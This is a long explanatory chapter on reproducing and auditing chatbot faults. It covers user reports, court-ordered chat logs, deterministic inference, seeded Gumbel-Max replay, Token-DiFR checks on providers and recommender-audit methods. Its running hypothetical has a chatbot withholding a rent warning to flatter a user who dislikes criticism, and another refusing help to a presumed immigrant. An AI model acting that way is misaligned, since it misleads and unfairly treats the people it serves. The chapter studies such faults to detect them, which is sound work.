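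Even very large collections of transcripts can have gaps that affect the conclusions. Claude Code stores session files on the user's computer. Before Anthropic explained the decline, a user named Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of these files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. The trade publication LeadDev reports her finding that Claude had shifted from reading files before it acted to editing them straight away. She also concluded that the model was reasoning much less. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that a recent change had hidden the model's reasoning from the interface, and that the stored files no longer contained it. She could therefore have mistaken missing records for reduced reasoning. This gap should not affect the order in which Claude read and edited files, so that part of her evidence is stronger.

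A provider can use its records to answer questions that users cannot answer from their own files. When another user supplied the identifiers of five faulty sessions, bcherny looked them up and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. He also found no reasoning logged on the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a software version number. He suggested a setting that forces the model to do a fixed amount of reasoning. One user replied that it made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's later account of the incident does not list this problem among the three causes, so the detailed log of five sessions did not explain the wider decline.

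A user's settings can greatly affect how often a model shows an odd behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that setting. User complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone prompted the first check. Screenshots, however, would not have revealed the connection to the Nerdy personality unless people had also reported which personality they used.

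### A correct report that nobody can repeat

Suppose the woman with the bakery learns from an accountant that her rent is far too high. She rereads the chatbot's answer, sees that it never mentioned the rent, and posts the full business plan and answer to warn others. She does not know that the chatbot has saved the note "User finds criticism discouraging and wants support for her bakery". The chatbot leaves out the rent warning in 80% of its answers with this note and in 2% without it.

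Suppose a user reports that her chatbot left out a warning when she asked about a plan, and twenty readers paste the plan into their own chats. There is a 67% chance that all of them get the warning. If they do, they will probably conclude that she misread the answer or edited it. Everything in her report is true, but it lacks a sentence from the chatbot's memory, which she didn't write and the transcript doesn't show. If she clears that memory before trying again, she probably won't be able to reproduce the fault either.

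She could find out more with 20 requests, ten with memory on and ten with it off, each in a new chat that leaves her memories unchanged. She should expect about eight of the ten answers with memory on to lack the warning, and probably none of the ten with it off. If memory made no difference, all eight bad answers would fall in the memory-on group by chance only about once in 2,800 times. Earlier examples needed hundreds of runs to compare two rates, but this difference is large enough for a patient user to detect.

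This test would show that something in her saved context matters, but not which note. If she found the note and published it, readers could paste it into their custom instructions and repeat the test. About 16 of the 20 should get an answer without the warning, if the note has the same effect in custom instructions as in memory.

### Forgery, cropping and privacy

Screenshots are easy to fake because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser, and image generators can produce a convincing picture of a chat that never took place. A share link is harder to forge because the page is on the provider's site, but even a genuine link can mislead. For example, someone could write custom instructions telling the chatbot to always side with landlords, then open a new chat and ask an innocent question about deposits. The link would show the question and the biased answer, but not the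 instructions.

Cropping can have the same effect with less effort. A screenshot may leave out an earlier message that asked the chatbot to play a villain. The person who posts it may not mean to deceive anyone, since people tend to share the part that surprised them.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. Even if that is true, the newspaper's transcripts prove that the model could produce the text, but not whether it did so for people who weren't trying to get it. The court would need records of ordinary use to determine that. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang considered such records relevant to both the alleged infringement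 and OpenAI's accusation.

Privacy is a harder problem than forgery because the context others need to reproduce a fault is often what a user least wants to publish. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results, including some about health or personal relationships. The users had ticked an option that let search engines find the chats, but many apparently did not understand what it did. OpenAI withdrew the option and worked to have the pages removed from search results. After such an episode, a careful user may prefer to share a cropped screenshot, which protects their privacy but is weaker evidence.

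The need to publish personal context as evidence also affects which faults become public. A photographer whose chatbot recommends the wrong flash trigger can publish everything the chatbot has stored about her cameras. But the tenant who was refused a deposit letter might have to publish messages suggesting he is an immigrant in order to show that his background affected the refusal. Public complaints therefore probably underrepresent faults tied to sensitive traits.

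Users can avoid some of this exposure by reporting a fault privately through the product. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. After the 2026 incident, it credited people who had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. A private report gives engineers permission to look at the conversation, but other users never learn of it and cannot add their own evidence.

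### Collecting evidence systematically

Complaints come from people who noticed something wrong, so they cannot show how common a fault is. A public dataset of conversations avoids this problem if people join it before they know what answers they will get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo based their simulated users on one such dataset, WildChat, which collected chats from people who agreed to have them published in return for free access to OpenAI's models through the project's own site. Researchers can search the whole collection for a fault and count how often it appears.

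WildChat is less useful for faults that depend on user context. Its conversations took place outside ChatGPT, so they lack ChatGPT's memory and system prompt. People who know that strangers will read their chats also probably avoid some subjects. Records that users donate from their own accounts are closer to everyday use.

Community auditing tools help users investigate together. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *WeAudit*, a system in which people compare a model's outputs side by side, write structured reports, and discuss and verify one another's findings. Forty-five users spent three weeks testing Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for harmful biases. The researchers then showed the results to ten people who work on generative AI in industry. They found the results useful and could imagine adding the tool to their own testing.

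In an earlier part of the study, one participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected that the model was biased in which objects it placed beside people, and then asked for the same man in the United States and in Africa. Most participants did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, but they often found harmful outputs once they did. A tool that only collects spontaneous complaints would probably miss some of these outputs.

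Stable Diffusion was a favorable case for this method because everyone tested the same model without personal history, and the interface in the early sessions produced eight images at a time, so participants could see some of the random variation. For a personalized chatbot, the tool would also need to record each user's context.

Someone also has to read the reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between people and AI agents. The agents suggest prompts to try, point out possible failures and draft a report, while the user explores, judges and reflects. Another agent combines findings from many sessions into a dashboard for the company's staff. The dashboard could help with mixed complaints like those Anthropic received in 2025, if it keeps details such as date, server and model. If it groups reports only by symptom, it could merge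 faults with different causes, and a fault that affects a few users might look too rare to matter.

### Chat logs in court

Outsiders have obtained their largest samples of ordinary chatbot use through lawsuits. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the *Times* first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, and the court eventually ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business, education and API customers.

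OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and offered to search for relevant conversations instead of handing over the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected both arguments, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He ruled on January 5, 2026, according to *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before the company added a filter against reproducing protected texts.

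The case was still ongoing in autumn 2026. On its page about the case, which has entries up to October 30, OpenAI says it has complied with the order for 20 million conversations. The page does not mention the 88 million. OpenAI adds that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a lawsuit of its own.

A random sample of this size could reveal very rare faults, which no group of volunteers could do by repeating questions. If one conversation in a million had a certain fault, the sample would include about 20 examples. If a reliable search found none, the rule of three would put the true rate below about one in 6.7 million, at least for the users and years the sample covers.

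But the plaintiffs may use the logs only for their case, under access controls meant to stop them from copying irrelevant conversations. OpenAI has also removed or masked personal information, which protects users but can remove clues about whether an answer depended on who was asking. The sample ends in November 2024, before ChatGPT began to build background summaries of its users, so it is a poor guide to personalization in current products.

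### Auditing within users' own conversations

Two proposals from 2026 would bring audits closer to the conversations where faults occur. Cha suggests letting users mark a harmful answer during a chat and, if they wish, explain what was wrong with it. Their comments would directly affect later answers, whereas today's feedback mostly goes to developers, who decide whether to act on it. Users could also see how people with similar experiences had described a harm, and accept, reject or modify that description. The immigrant tenant might learn from these descriptions that other people had received the same refusal.

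Cha also explains why relying on users in this way could be unfair. People whose needs match a chatbot's defaults rarely have to correct it, while others get more bad answers and must do more work to report them. They may also have to reveal more about themselves to explain what went wrong, which may lead to stereotyped answers, but if they say nothing, they keep getting bad ones. Cha therefore wants reporting to be voluntary and argues that safety should not depend on users' labor. Shared descriptions would reduce the work, but someone still has to write the first one, and a company could ignore it.

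The objection is strongest for faults that affect only a few people. Any user can report a bad answer that everyone gets, but if only immigrants get it, only they can report it from experience. Researchers could also find it by posing as immigrants, and the provider could find it by checking its own records.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the work to researchers. Its method, *Situated Interaction Auditing*, uses counterfactual pairs of messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user, whether through names and similar surface clues, writing style, or direct statements of identity. An auditor could send the tenant's request for a deposit letter in fluent and less fluent English, then repeat it with the sentence "I moved here last year". Testing both indirect clues and direct statements matters because explicitly mentioning a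 trait such as race can trigger safeguards that hide how the model behaves when it infers the trait.

Abeliuk and colleagues ask auditors to use clues that occur in real conversations and to choose their measures in advance, so that they cannot report only the ones that show a difference. Their own study varied Chilean first and last names in nine kinds of task on three models. The wording, tone and content of the answers changed with the names, most consistently in questions about employment. A Chilean name can suggest both ethnicity and social class, so the names alone cannot show which one the models responded to.

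This method saves users most of the work and does not require them to publish private chats. But as Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge, a test with a single message misses the effects of clues that build up in a chatbot's memory over months. A good user report may also be the only way to learn that a certain combination of clues matters.

### What a useful report should contain

Software security researchers have long used structured reports, with fixed fields that help a stranger repeat a fault. A chatbot report needs additional fields for chance and user context. At a minimum, it should contain:

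- **The conversation:** the complete text from the first message, preferably as a share link or an exported file.
- **The time:** the date, hour and time zone, so that the provider can compare the report with recent changes.
- **The product:** the model name, the app or website, its version number if visible, and the subscription.
- **The settings:** the chosen personality and effort level, and any tools the chatbot used, such as web search.
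- **The user context:** custom instructions, relevant memories, and whether past chats or linked accounts were on. Users who want to keep some of this private should say that they have left something out.
- **The attempts:** how many times the user asked, how many answers showed the fault, and whether each attempt was in a new chat.
- **A comparison:** the results of the same number of attempts with personalization off, if the product allows it.
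- **The fault:** what was wrong with the answer and what a good answer would have included.
- **An identifier:** the feedback or session number, which lets the provider find its own log of the request.

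## Replaying a conversation with the same random seed

A user who gets a bad answer rarely has everything that went into it, but the provider may have logged most of it. *Seeded replay* means running a logged request again with the same model, inputs, settings and seed. If the replay produces the original text, the provider knows the report is genuine, even if the fault appears only once in a million answers. The provider can then change one input at a time to look for the cause.

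On an ordinary server, however, the same request can get a different answer even with the same seed or at temperature zero.

### Why identical requests give different answers

Computers round the numbers in a language model after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each token comes from many sums that are rounded in this way, so it also depends on the order of the additions, though the errors are much smaller.

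The order of the additions changes because servers use hardware more efficiently by processing requests from many users in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute a whole sum on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and then add the partial results. Adding the numbers in this different order shifts the scores slightly.

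Thinking Machines attributes the different results to the number of requests other people send at the same moment, which users cannot control. It rejects the more common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result every time when a model generates text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the content of the other requests does not affect the answer. Their number changes only how the sums used to compute the answer are grouped.

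A tiny shift changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3 235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

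Once two runs of the same request differ, their texts rarely match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Many answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most shared almost no further stretches of text.

Server load can affect whether a model's answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3 30B-A3B at temperature zero under three levels of load. The wording changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the benchmark score hid nearly all of these changes.

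### What exact repeatability costs

A server has *batch invariance* if a request gets the same output no matter which other requests share its batch. *CoRun* (2026) adds that the request's position in the batch must not matter either. The most direct way to achieve this is to rewrite the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic, so that they always add numbers in the same order. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

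The rewritten kernels are slower. When Thinking Machines tested a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds on a later version with one improved kernel. vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving models, have since added deterministic modes based on this approach.

Turning on deterministic mode for one request can slow every request in the same batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels, rechecks recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, and rolls back if it finds a mismatch. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests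 that don't need determinism skip the check.

Exact replay is better suited to planned tests than to investigating complaints. It requires the original answer to have been generated deterministically too, and a provider cannot know in advance which answers people will complain about, so it would have to make all its traffic deterministic.

Deterministic inference may now be fast enough for practical use. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which batch size affects the choice between them. Xin and colleagues report that it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the software could finish them. The tests used open models on at most eight processors, so the overhead for a product with hundreds of millions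 of users remains uncertain.

Batch invariance alone does not guarantee that a seed will reproduce the same answer. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded answers still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. With Detent, which refuses unseeded sampling when set up for replay, all 512 seeded answers from each of three models replayed exactly in different batches. Exact replay also requires the same model, software version, type of processor and kernel settings, so a provider that replaces its hardware may no longer be able to reproduce old answers exactly.

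Setting a seed therefore does not guarantee the same output. vLLM lets the client choose a seed for each request, which fixes the random draws but not the server's rounding. Developers cannot use temperature zero instead with GPT-6 Astra or Claude 5 Sonnet.

### How a seed selects a token

To check an answer that does not replay exactly, it helps to know how the seed enters the calculation. Most modern serving software uses a procedure called *Gumbel-Max sampling*, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. For each new token, it has five steps:

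1. Discard all but the *k* highest-scoring tokens (*top-k* filtering).
2. Of those, keep the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit *p* (*top-p* filtering).
3. Use the seed to draw a random number, the *Gumbel noise*, for every token.
4. Multiply each token's noise by the temperature, add the result to its score and find the highest total.
5. Output the token with that total.

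If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ and noise *g*ᵢ, and the temperature is τ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

*u*ᵢ + τ*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *r*ᵢ)

and *r*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. This particular noise makes each remaining token win with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it. The procedure works like a race in which every token has a random finishing time and a higher score makes an early finish more likely. Its advantage for replay is that all the chance is in the noise, which the seed reproduces, while everything about the question and the user is in the scores.

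Suppose the woman with the bakery has pasted in her business plan, and the chatbot has written "Your plan is" so far. Three candidates remain for the next word, and the temperature is 1.

| Next word | Score | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total | Shortfall from the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 2.0 | 53% | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| ambitious | 1.6 | 35% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| sound | 0.5 | 12% | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

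"Risky" has the highest score, but "ambitious" wins because its noise is higher.

### Checking an answer despite rounding errors

The last column is the basis of *Token-DiFR*, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose for checking whether a provider ran a model correctly. A verifier with its own copy of the model recomputes the scores, adds the noise from the shared seed and finds the token it would have chosen, *v*. If the provider delivered token *d*, the shortfall is

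δ = (*u*ᵥ + τ*g*ᵥ) − (*u*_d + τ*g*_d)

If the baker's answer continued with "ambitious", δ is zero. If it continued with "risky", the shortfall of 0.2 could be a rounding error, but an unusually large one, since only about one token in 1,000 had a shortfall above 0.12 with Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware. If it continued with "sound", the shortfall of 2.2 would suggest that the provider used a different model, settings or seed. Without the seed, nobody could object to "sound", because an honest model would pick it 12% of the time.

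The verifier feeds the delivered text into the model and recomputes the scores at each position from the delivered words before it, rather than generating a new answer. A mismatch at one position therefore doesn't affect later positions, whereas in an ordinary replay it would change the text the model continues from. If 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, an ordinary replay would reproduce a full 500-token answer only about once in 24,000 attempts. Checking a finished text is also faster than generating one, because the model can process all the positions together.

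Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 2,000 prompts. They report that over 98% of tokens match, but the rate varies with the setup. The verifier ran on an H200 graphics processor.

| How the provider ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, on an H200 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Correctly, on an older A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
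| Correctly, with different serving software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| With 4-bit quantization | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| With the wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The bottom row shows that a high match rate is weak evidence by itself. One token is often so much more probable than the others that almost any noise selects it, so even the wrong seed gives the right token most of the time. The size of the shortfalls is more informative.

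*Quantization* means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation, here with 4 bits each instead of 16. It can make answers worse, and a provider might do it without telling customers. Token-DiFR needed 300 tokens to detect it reliably. At that length, text from the quantized Qwen3 30B-A3B had a higher average shortfall than correctly generated text in more than 99.9% of comparisons. With false alarms limited to 1%, Token-DiFR would still miss some cases at 300 tokens, but almost none at 1,000.

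Smaller errors are harder to find when the hardware differs. With a mixture of A100 and H200 processors, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was still hard to detect in Qwen3 30B-A3B after 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug, somewhat like one of Anthropic's in 2025, that picked at random between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. In the mixed set-up, the average shortfall did not reveal the bug. Counting only the largest shortfalls revealed it, but required 10,000 tokens. Most single answers are far shorter than that, so the method is better at finding a fault in a provider's traffic than at settling one user's complaint.

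### When the weights or the seed are missing

The verifier needs the model's *weights*, the parameters set by training. Outsiders have these only for open models, so only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights could use Token-DiFR on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

An outsider can check an open model without a seed by requesting answers at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model. Answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but both companies used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the gap, so a difference doesn't prove worse quality. Matching answers are also limited evidence, because a dishonest company could run the full model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

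Karvonen and colleagues contrast their method with *model equality testing*, developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which needs no weights, scores or seeds from the provider. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets could have come from the same source. One version counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If *k* is this similarity, *a* and *a*′ are answers from the service, and *b* and *b*′ are answers from the trusted copy, the test statistic is

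E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

where E is the average over pairs. It is zero if the two sources behave identically and grows if answers resemble others from their own source more than those from the other one.

This makes the test less precise, because many different texts are compatible with the same probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues fooled a simple statistical test by lowering the temperature of a quantized model until its answers looked typical on average, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. They did not try this attack on the test by Gao and colleagues, so it is unknown whether that test can withstand it.

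Model equality testing could help researchers study personalization by comparing answers from two user profiles on the same closed product. A clear difference would show that the profile affects the answers, but it would not explain how any particular answer came about.

When the weights are available but nobody kept the seed, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) can work backwards from a text to noise that would have made the model write it. For each position, the method draws random noise conditioned on the model choosing the observed token. This is useful for experiments, but it cannot show that a transcript is genuine, because such noise exists for any text to which the model gives a nonzero probability, including a forged one.

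### What a provider has to log

The words the user typed are only a small part of the input for a personalized answer, and much of the rest may change within days. A replay needs the following records.

| Record | Why the provider cannot look it up later |
|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | The provider may have edited it |
| Memory and custom instructions as they stood at the time | The user or a background process may have changed or deleted them |
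| Passages retrieved from past chats and files, in their original order | A new search may select other passages |
| Results from tools, such as web pages and emails | The pages may have changed, and a new search may find others |
| Every token of the conversation, including hidden reasoning | The visible text omits the reasoning that influenced it |
| Exact model version, and any content filter that acted on the answer | A product name can cover several versions |
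| Sampling method, its settings, the seed and the place reached in the random series | The same seed gives other tokens with another method or starting point |
| Server software, type and number of processors, and kernel settings | These determine the rounding |

The safest course is to store the exact sequence of tokens that the software sent to the model, because this captures the first four rows as the model received them. The provider should also label which tokens came from memory, a search or the user. Without these labels, it could repeat the answer but would struggle to remove one memory without changing anything else.

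If the chatbot used tools, the replay must supply the recorded results instead of running the tools again. A second run could send another email or save a new memory, which would change the user's context during the investigation.

The randomness needed to replay a conversation takes little space to store. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the random number generator's internal state at each step, which in common software is 16 whole numbers, instead of a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. The input takes more space. If an average request contains 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes each, a billion requests a day produce about 40 terabytes before compression, which a large provider could probably afford to keep for a few weeks.

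Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than storage. A full log keeps memories that the user has since deleted, as well as passages from private chats and emails. A provider could delete logs after a month unless a user has reported them. But the woman with the bakery might not learn that the advice was bad until the business had been losing money for six months, and by then the log would be gone.

### Changing only the user's profile

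A provider that can replay an answer can also check what the model would have written for a different user. In a *counterfactual replay*, the provider keeps the question, model and seed the same, changes only the user's profile, and compares the two answers. This is a counterfactual pair in which both runs also use the same random draws.

Suppose the provider suspects that the model produced "ambitious" because of the saved note that the baker finds criticism discouraging. It first replays the request unchanged and gets "ambitious" again. It then removes the note, which raises the score of "risky" from 2.0 to 2.6. With the same noise, the total for "risky" is now 2.9, which beats the 2.5 for "ambitious". Nothing else changed, so the note caused the model to produce "ambitious" instead of "risky". If the provider had drawn new noise, "risky" would have come up 53% of the time even with the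 note in place, so a single comparison would have shown almost nothing about the note's effect.

Gumbel-Max sampling also avoids many needless changes to the output. If a change in the input makes the chosen token more likely relative to all the others, sampling with the same noise will produce it again. Chatzi and colleagues call this *counterfactual stability*. They tested it by replacing one token in answers from two small open models and regenerating the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew new noise.

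Over many comparisons, shared noise can reduce the number of runs needed. Let *X* be 1 if the chatbot refuses a request with one profile, and *Y* be 1 if it refuses with another. The uncertainty in the difference between the two refusal rates depends on

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Y*), measures how much the two results rise and fall together. It is zero for separate random draws and usually positive for shared ones, and a positive covariance makes the total smaller.

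Suppose the chatbot refuses to write the tenant's letter about his deposit 20% of the time when his profile suggests that he is an immigrant and 10% of the time when it does not, and that the decision depends on a single token with two options. With separate draws, the variance of the difference between the two outcomes is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25. With shared draws, any noise that leads to a refusal without the immigrant details also leads to one with them. The chatbot therefore refuses both versions 10% of the time and only the immigrant's version another 10%, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.10², or 0.09. The number of pairs needed to detect the difference falls from 196 to about 71.

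The number of samples saved in practice depends on how similar the two sets of probabilities are. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) compared different models on multiple-choice questions using the same noise. For two Llama models of different sizes, shared noise gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples on computer science questions. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. The paper did not test user profiles, but the same mathematics applies because a profile also changes the next-token probabilities. Adding a single memory may be closer to comparing similar models.

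An auditor's choice of measure matters because shared noise changes how often one answer beats the other but not the average difference between two profiles. With separate draws, the chatbot would refuse only the immigrant's version in 18% of pairs and only the other version in 8%. With shared draws, these figures are 10% and 0%. The difference is 10 points each time, but an auditor who reported only the 18% and the 10% would seem to have found two effects of different sizes. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with three or more models, such head-to-head results can even rank them differently.

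Counterfactual replay can also reveal effects that cancel out in group averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They switched each person's sex and had the model regenerate the rest of the record with the same random noise. After the switch, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most women's stayed the same or rose. The experiment used only 114 invented people and one small model, so it is better as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of bias in today's chatbots.

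### How one early word can undo the benefit

The savings assume that the two answers stay similar, but long answers often diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a ship's captain called Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and replayed the rest with the same noise. The next sentence was identical, and both captains found the legendary island. But Lyra reached for treasure and ended up alone, while Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back, even though nothing in the plot depended on the name.

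The seed fixes the noise at each token position, regardless of the text there. Once the two answers differ by a word, the same noise at the fortieth token may help choose a verb in one and a comma in the other, so it no longer pushes them in the same direction. The covariance shrinks toward zero, and the comparison becomes about as noisy as one with separate seeds.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem when they changed the model instead of the input. They altered an old model, GPT-2 XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. When they replayed sentences about the museum, the city changed as intended, but so did unrelated details later in the text. Someone who compared only the finished texts might think the edit had directly caused every difference, when some may have followed from one changed word.

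Giving the noise more weight can keep answers closer together. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) recovered noise from students' writing and reused it while a model rewrote the text to earn a different grade. A setting called β multiplies the noise, and higher values keep the new version closer to the original. This is useful for teaching, but multiplying the noise has the same effect as raising the temperature, so an auditor who did it would be testing the model at a setting that its users don't have.

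A provider can instead look for the first token that the profile changes. It feeds the original answer into the model with the changed profile and recomputes the totals at each position, as in Token-DiFR. The first position where a different token has the highest total is where the two answers would diverge. If that token begins a refusal or removes a warning, the provider has found a likely cause without comparing two long texts. If the answers diverge at a harmless synonym, the provider needs many more seeds to learn whether the profile changes the advice.

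This is probably harder with models that reason before they answer. A changed profile can alter a word early in the hidden reasoning, thousands of tokens before the visible answer, and most of the benefit of shared noise may be gone by the time that answer begins.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two sampling methods can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactual answers from the same original. A claim about what one person would have received, such as "without this note, she would have read a warning", is therefore true only relative to a particular sampling method. For a provider investigating its own product, the relevant method is the one it used. The average effect of the note over many seeds does not depend on which of these methods is used, so it is a better basis for a general claim.

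### What a replay cannot settle

A successful replay shows where an answer came from but not whether the answer was bad, since a model that has learned to flatter people will reproduce its flattery exactly. Someone still has to decide, for example, that advice about a bakery should mention the rent, or that a recent immigrant should get help with a letter.

A failed replay is harder to interpret because the user may have edited the transcript, or the provider may have changed its hardware, lost a retrieved passage or logged the wrong model version. The failure is evidence that the user edited the transcript only if the provider can show that its replays normally succeed.

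Outsiders must also trust the provider's log. A provider that chose its seeds after answering could search for one that made a convenient answer look like the result of random sampling. Users could prevent this by choosing the seed themselves, as they can with vLLM, or the provider could commit to its seeds in advance.

Finally, a replay covers only one request from one person. The provider can run it again with 100 new seeds to estimate how often the baker would have missed the warning. But the result does not show how many other users received similar advice, because they have different memories and ask about different plans. To find out, the provider would have to look at their conversations too.

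## What audits of recommender systems teach

Outside researchers don't have the records that a chatbot provider can search to learn how many users got a bad answer. They faced the same problem with search engines and with *recommender systems*, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. Two people's feeds rarely match, so you can't check a complaint about another person's feed by opening your own. Researchers have spent more than a decade developing ways to study these systems from outside, and much of what they learned applies to chatbots.

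### Five types of audit

One early case of a biased algorithm was easy to spot. American Airlines owned SABRE, a system travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American one that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to favor its own flights. In 1984 a federal regulator required such systems to disclose their sorting rules to anyone who asked.

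In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) tell this story to introduce a harder problem, which is that when a system personalizes its output, one person's tests are unlikely to show how it treats everyone else. They propose adapting the *audit study*, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical study of hiring, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. Testing a chatbot with a counterfactual pair is similar. Sandvig and colleagues describe five types of audit for online platforms.

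| Type | What researchers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's code | Companies keep it secret, and it reveals little without the data it runs on |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect their records | Users misremember, and the sample may miss the people affected |
| Scraping audit | Send many automated requests and save the results | The requests may not resemble a real user's, and may break the platform's terms |
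| Sock puppet audit | Use programs that pose as users | The legal risk is similar, and the accounts are false |
| Crowdsourced audit | Have paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks | Recruiting enough people is expensive |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the last type was the most promising because American computer-crime law let researchers pay users to carry out the tests, though it seemed to forbid sock puppets, which are programs that act like users. They expected the law to make sock puppets unworkable in most important cases. Researchers have since used them by the hundred thousand, and some now cite a federal court decision in a case named after Sandvig as permission to break a platform's terms for research.

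### Identical accounts as a noise baseline

Two accounts can get different search results for reasons unrelated to their owners. The search engine may update its index between the two searches, send them to different data centers or include one account in an experiment. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues accounted for this by running two identical accounts side by side, so any difference between the two accounts' results had to be noise.

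The researchers recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through the researchers' own server. Whenever a search came in, the server sent the same one from two fresh control accounts at the same moment and to the same address at the search company. The researchers then compared the results position by position and estimated the effect of personalization as

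P(participant's result differs from a control's) − P(the two controls' results differ)

The average was 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. With only one control account, the researchers would have had to count all the noise as personalization.

They also found that one search could affect the next. On Google, searching for "touring" after "test" brought up pages about the Turing test. This *carry-over effect* disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between searches.

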